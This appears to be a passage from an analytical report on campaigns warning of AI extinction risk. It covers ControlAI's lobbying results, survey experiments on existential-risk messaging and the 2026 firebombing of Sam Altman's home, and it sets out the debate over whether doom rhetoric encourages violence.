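ControlAI's success rate rose as the campaign went on. According to the assessment, 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate covers the first 140 people briefed, and a third of the first 70 signed, then about 45 of the second 70 must have signed, or nearly two in three. The two rates may not count exactly the same people, and some of the early group may have signed late. García Martínez advises keeping most of a pitch unchanged, so better wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The growing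 list of colleagues who had already signed must have helped. She also credits sexualised deepfakes, which had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate, and the visible advance of AI in everyday life.

No one knows how many of these politicians would have spoken up without ControlAI, because the campaign had no comparison group. Those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting may also have been more receptive than those who ignored the email. ControlAI could test its effect at little expense in its newer campaigns in Canada, Germany and the United States. It could brief a randomly chosen half of the willing lawmakers first, then compare what the two halves said about AI before briefing the rest.

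Some signatories never heard the explanation. The 48.5 per cent leaves out politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps 40 or 50 of the 125 signed without a briefing. This matters by ControlAI's own standard, because Andrea writes that without "genuine understanding and conviction", people and countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence. A country would have to give up far more under a prohibition than a backbencher does by signing a statement.

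Few of the signatories could impose one anyway. The assessment found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. ControlAI chose to focus on backbenchers and peers, so the comparison is a little unfair, but ministers decide most of what becomes law.

### Experiments with AI warnings

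Researchers can avoid some of these problems with survey experiments that randomly assign which message each person sees. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that campaigns like ControlAI's, by talking about extinction, make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

Three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

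The extinction headlines slightly increased fear of extinction. On a five-point scale of what AI might be capable of causing, they raised ratings of existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

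This is good evidence about individuals, but the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and found the complaint largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms had in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction. Still, a survey of the public can't show what a government with time for only one AI bill would choose to put in it.

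A different experiment is less encouraging for the activists. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent picked the most and least compelling message from each of 15 sets of four. Jobs scored highest on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the age group that found existential risk most compelling, it came fourth.

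Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Their method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it only ranks messages against one another, and even the lowest-ranked message can be effective. In polls they cite, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 57 per cent in their own survey who said they worry about jobs. Respondents also only predicted what would move them, and were not asked to act, for example by signing something. In focus groups, people who cared about their jobs seldom saw a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

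The closest thing to a test of the longer argument took place at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and objections for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, Greg Kestin, compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

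| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their views most, perhaps because the others had already heard the argument and made up their minds, or perhaps because newcomers couldn't spot its weak points. The experts' result comes from only two people, so it can't settle the question. The event also had no control group, the speaker helped to write up the results, and people who come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical voters. 93 per cent of them already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction before Soares spoke.

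None of these studies compares a long argument with a short one. Hoes and Gilardi used only headlines, Trippenbach and colleagues deliberately kept their messages to about the same length, and everyone at Harvard heard the same talk. Participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) read longer packets, one of them full of doomsday articles, but the study mainly compares packets that describe AI in human terms with packets that don't. To learn whether the missing premises matter, researchers could give some people ControlAI's statement and others all seven premises, show both groups a good rebuttal, and question them again a month later. García Martínez expects people to forget a dense argument quickly, while a defender of the full case would expect people who had read only the short version to change their minds after reading the rebuttal, and both could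 be right.

### One hundred and ten million views

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had not mobilised the public. A warning at least reached the public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had drawn more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

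Hubinger was first author of the 2019 paper that separated inner from outer alignment, so few people are better qualified to explain why training might produce the wrong goal. But the public heard his estimate and job title. Some people took the post for a blunder and others for fear marketing by a company about to sell shares. Axios explained that a 10 per cent estimate can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside the laboratories heard a safety alarm.

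The episode counts against the idea that most people will always turn away from talk of extinction. It doesn't show that a short argument from campaigners would have had the same effect, because the messengers were insiders and one of them had just given up his job. Views also don't measure action. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Axios pointed out that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them heard about extinction.

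### Jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power

Campaigners could use that discontent by adding other harms to their case. A politician who finds extinction far-fetched may have constituents who have lost work to AI, or whose faces appear in sexualised deepfakes. These harms are already happening, and campaigners can explain them without a theory of machine goals.

The gain in numbers could be large. Suppose that 20 per cent of lawmakers would support new restrictions on AI because of extinction, 40 per cent because of jobs and 30 per cent because of deepfakes, and that these opinions are independent of one another. The share with at least one reason is

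1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 66 per cent.

That is more than three times the support that extinction alone would attract. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for something like this. They expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue, and so create demand for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

But such a coalition agrees only that something should be done. If Parliament banned sexualised deepfakes and paid for retraining, about 70 per cent of these imaginary supporters would have what they wanted. They would then have no reason to vote for a ban on superintelligence, which would do little about existing chatbots and image generators.

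Concern about concentrated power fits a ban on superintelligence more closely, because the ban would also stop any company or government from using superintelligence to rule. Yet someone who worried only about power might accept a superintelligence that many countries owned together. According to the full case, shared ownership would not reduce the danger from a system that pursued the wrong goal.

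ControlAI has mostly refused the trade. On its page about its work in the United States, it declines to support policies that do not address extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres. This loses it some obvious allies, since many Americans are already fighting data centres near their homes. But a moratorium in one country could send the same computers to another, and ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building a superintelligence anywhere. Keeping to one subject also fits García Martínez's rule against changing the message to please each audience. A campaigner who feared extinction but talked mainly about jobs could be accused of hiding the real motive.

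### What certainty cost Stop AI

Although mentioning other harms brings in people who disagree about the danger, claims of certainty can drive away people who agree about it. When Stop AI announced in October 2024 that AGI had a more than 99 per cent chance of causing human extinction, a sympathiser praised the protesters for acting but strongly wished they would drop the figure. This reader warned that even their natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they broadly agreed with Stop AI but not with its claim that extinction was certain. Another reader objected that the press release sounded like the work of cranks, and a third called "you can't prove it, therefore I'm right" a weak argument.

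One reader who doubted the figure still thought the research behind it was worth exploring. Ellen, the Stop AI organiser, replied to critics that a conclusion can sound extreme and still follow from sound premises, and asked them to find the faulty step. This is a reasonable request to make of people who have read a long essay, but those who had read only the press release had very few steps to examine, so they had to judge the group by how plausible its number sounded.

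Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that stark warnings have a similar effect on the wider public. They cite research in which reminders of death make people defensive, and suggest that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the warning. They did not set out to compare degrees of certainty, so nobody knows whether "might kill everyone" would have worked better.

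### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. According to federal charges described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about a plan to kill Altman. The document referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI chief executives. He also faces state charges, including attempted murder. At a court appearance on 8 July, the judge scheduled his preliminary hearing, and more came out about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

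Both PauseAI and Stop AI had encountered him online. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years but had never held a role or attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to Stop AI's account, reported by Fortune, he joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting.

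Within days, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She blamed people like Yudkowsky who keep insisting that extinction is imminent. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) argued that the apocalyptic framing may have become dangerous in itself.

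Weiss-Blatt could also point to an earlier case involving a prominent member of an activist group rather than a stranger on a public forum. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence, the group's central rule, allegedly assaulted another of its leaders, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed him that year and remains committed to non-violence.

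Others warned against blaming the movement. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, distinguished groups that want to destroy technology by force from groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thought ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment. PauseAI defended itself by arguing that if peaceful movements disappeared, people would still be frightened, but they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Agustín Covarrubias, whose non-profit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risks, did not think the AI safety community was to blame, but accepted that some people can take arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme action. He wanted the community to work to prevent such action.

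Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that AI chief executives had been talking in existential terms for a decade, and quoted Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So if frightening language causes violence, the companies share the responsibility.

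The evidence supports only part of Weiss-Blatt's case. If the charges are accurate, fear of extinction was part of the suspect's reasoning. That doesn't show that more cautious language from campaigners would have stopped him, and one case can't show how often such talk leads to violence. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Extinction is also not the only grievance. That same month, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Researchers at GNET (2026), a network that studies extremism and technology, trace attacks on technologists and academics back at least to the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign began in 1978.

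Claims of near-certain doom may make violence more likely, because someone who expects to die soon anyway has less to lose. But lower estimates wouldn't remove the danger. A 5 per cent chance of extinction, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, still implies 400 million expected deaths, and someone who believes that high stakes excuse murder could use that figure to justify it.

Yudkowsky answered that reasoning after the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that non-violent movements achieve their aims more often, and that groups which abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. A commenter cited a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about non-violent protest made them more favourable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent protest had no clear effect.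 Several readers were uneasy that an essay about attempted murder spent so long on whether violence works, since the attempt would be wrong even if it did.

The full case contains another reason why killing a chief executive wouldn't work. If competition drives the race, the successor would carry on with it. A reader of PauseAI's main page, which blames incentives, could work this out, but someone who read *The Race to AGI*, where ControlAI blames a deluded minority, could wrongly conclude that the danger would shrink if a few of them were gone. The news reports don't connect the suspect with that page, and ControlAI asks its readers to write to their lawmakers. Even so, campaigners who want to discourage violence have a practical reason to explain the race properly.
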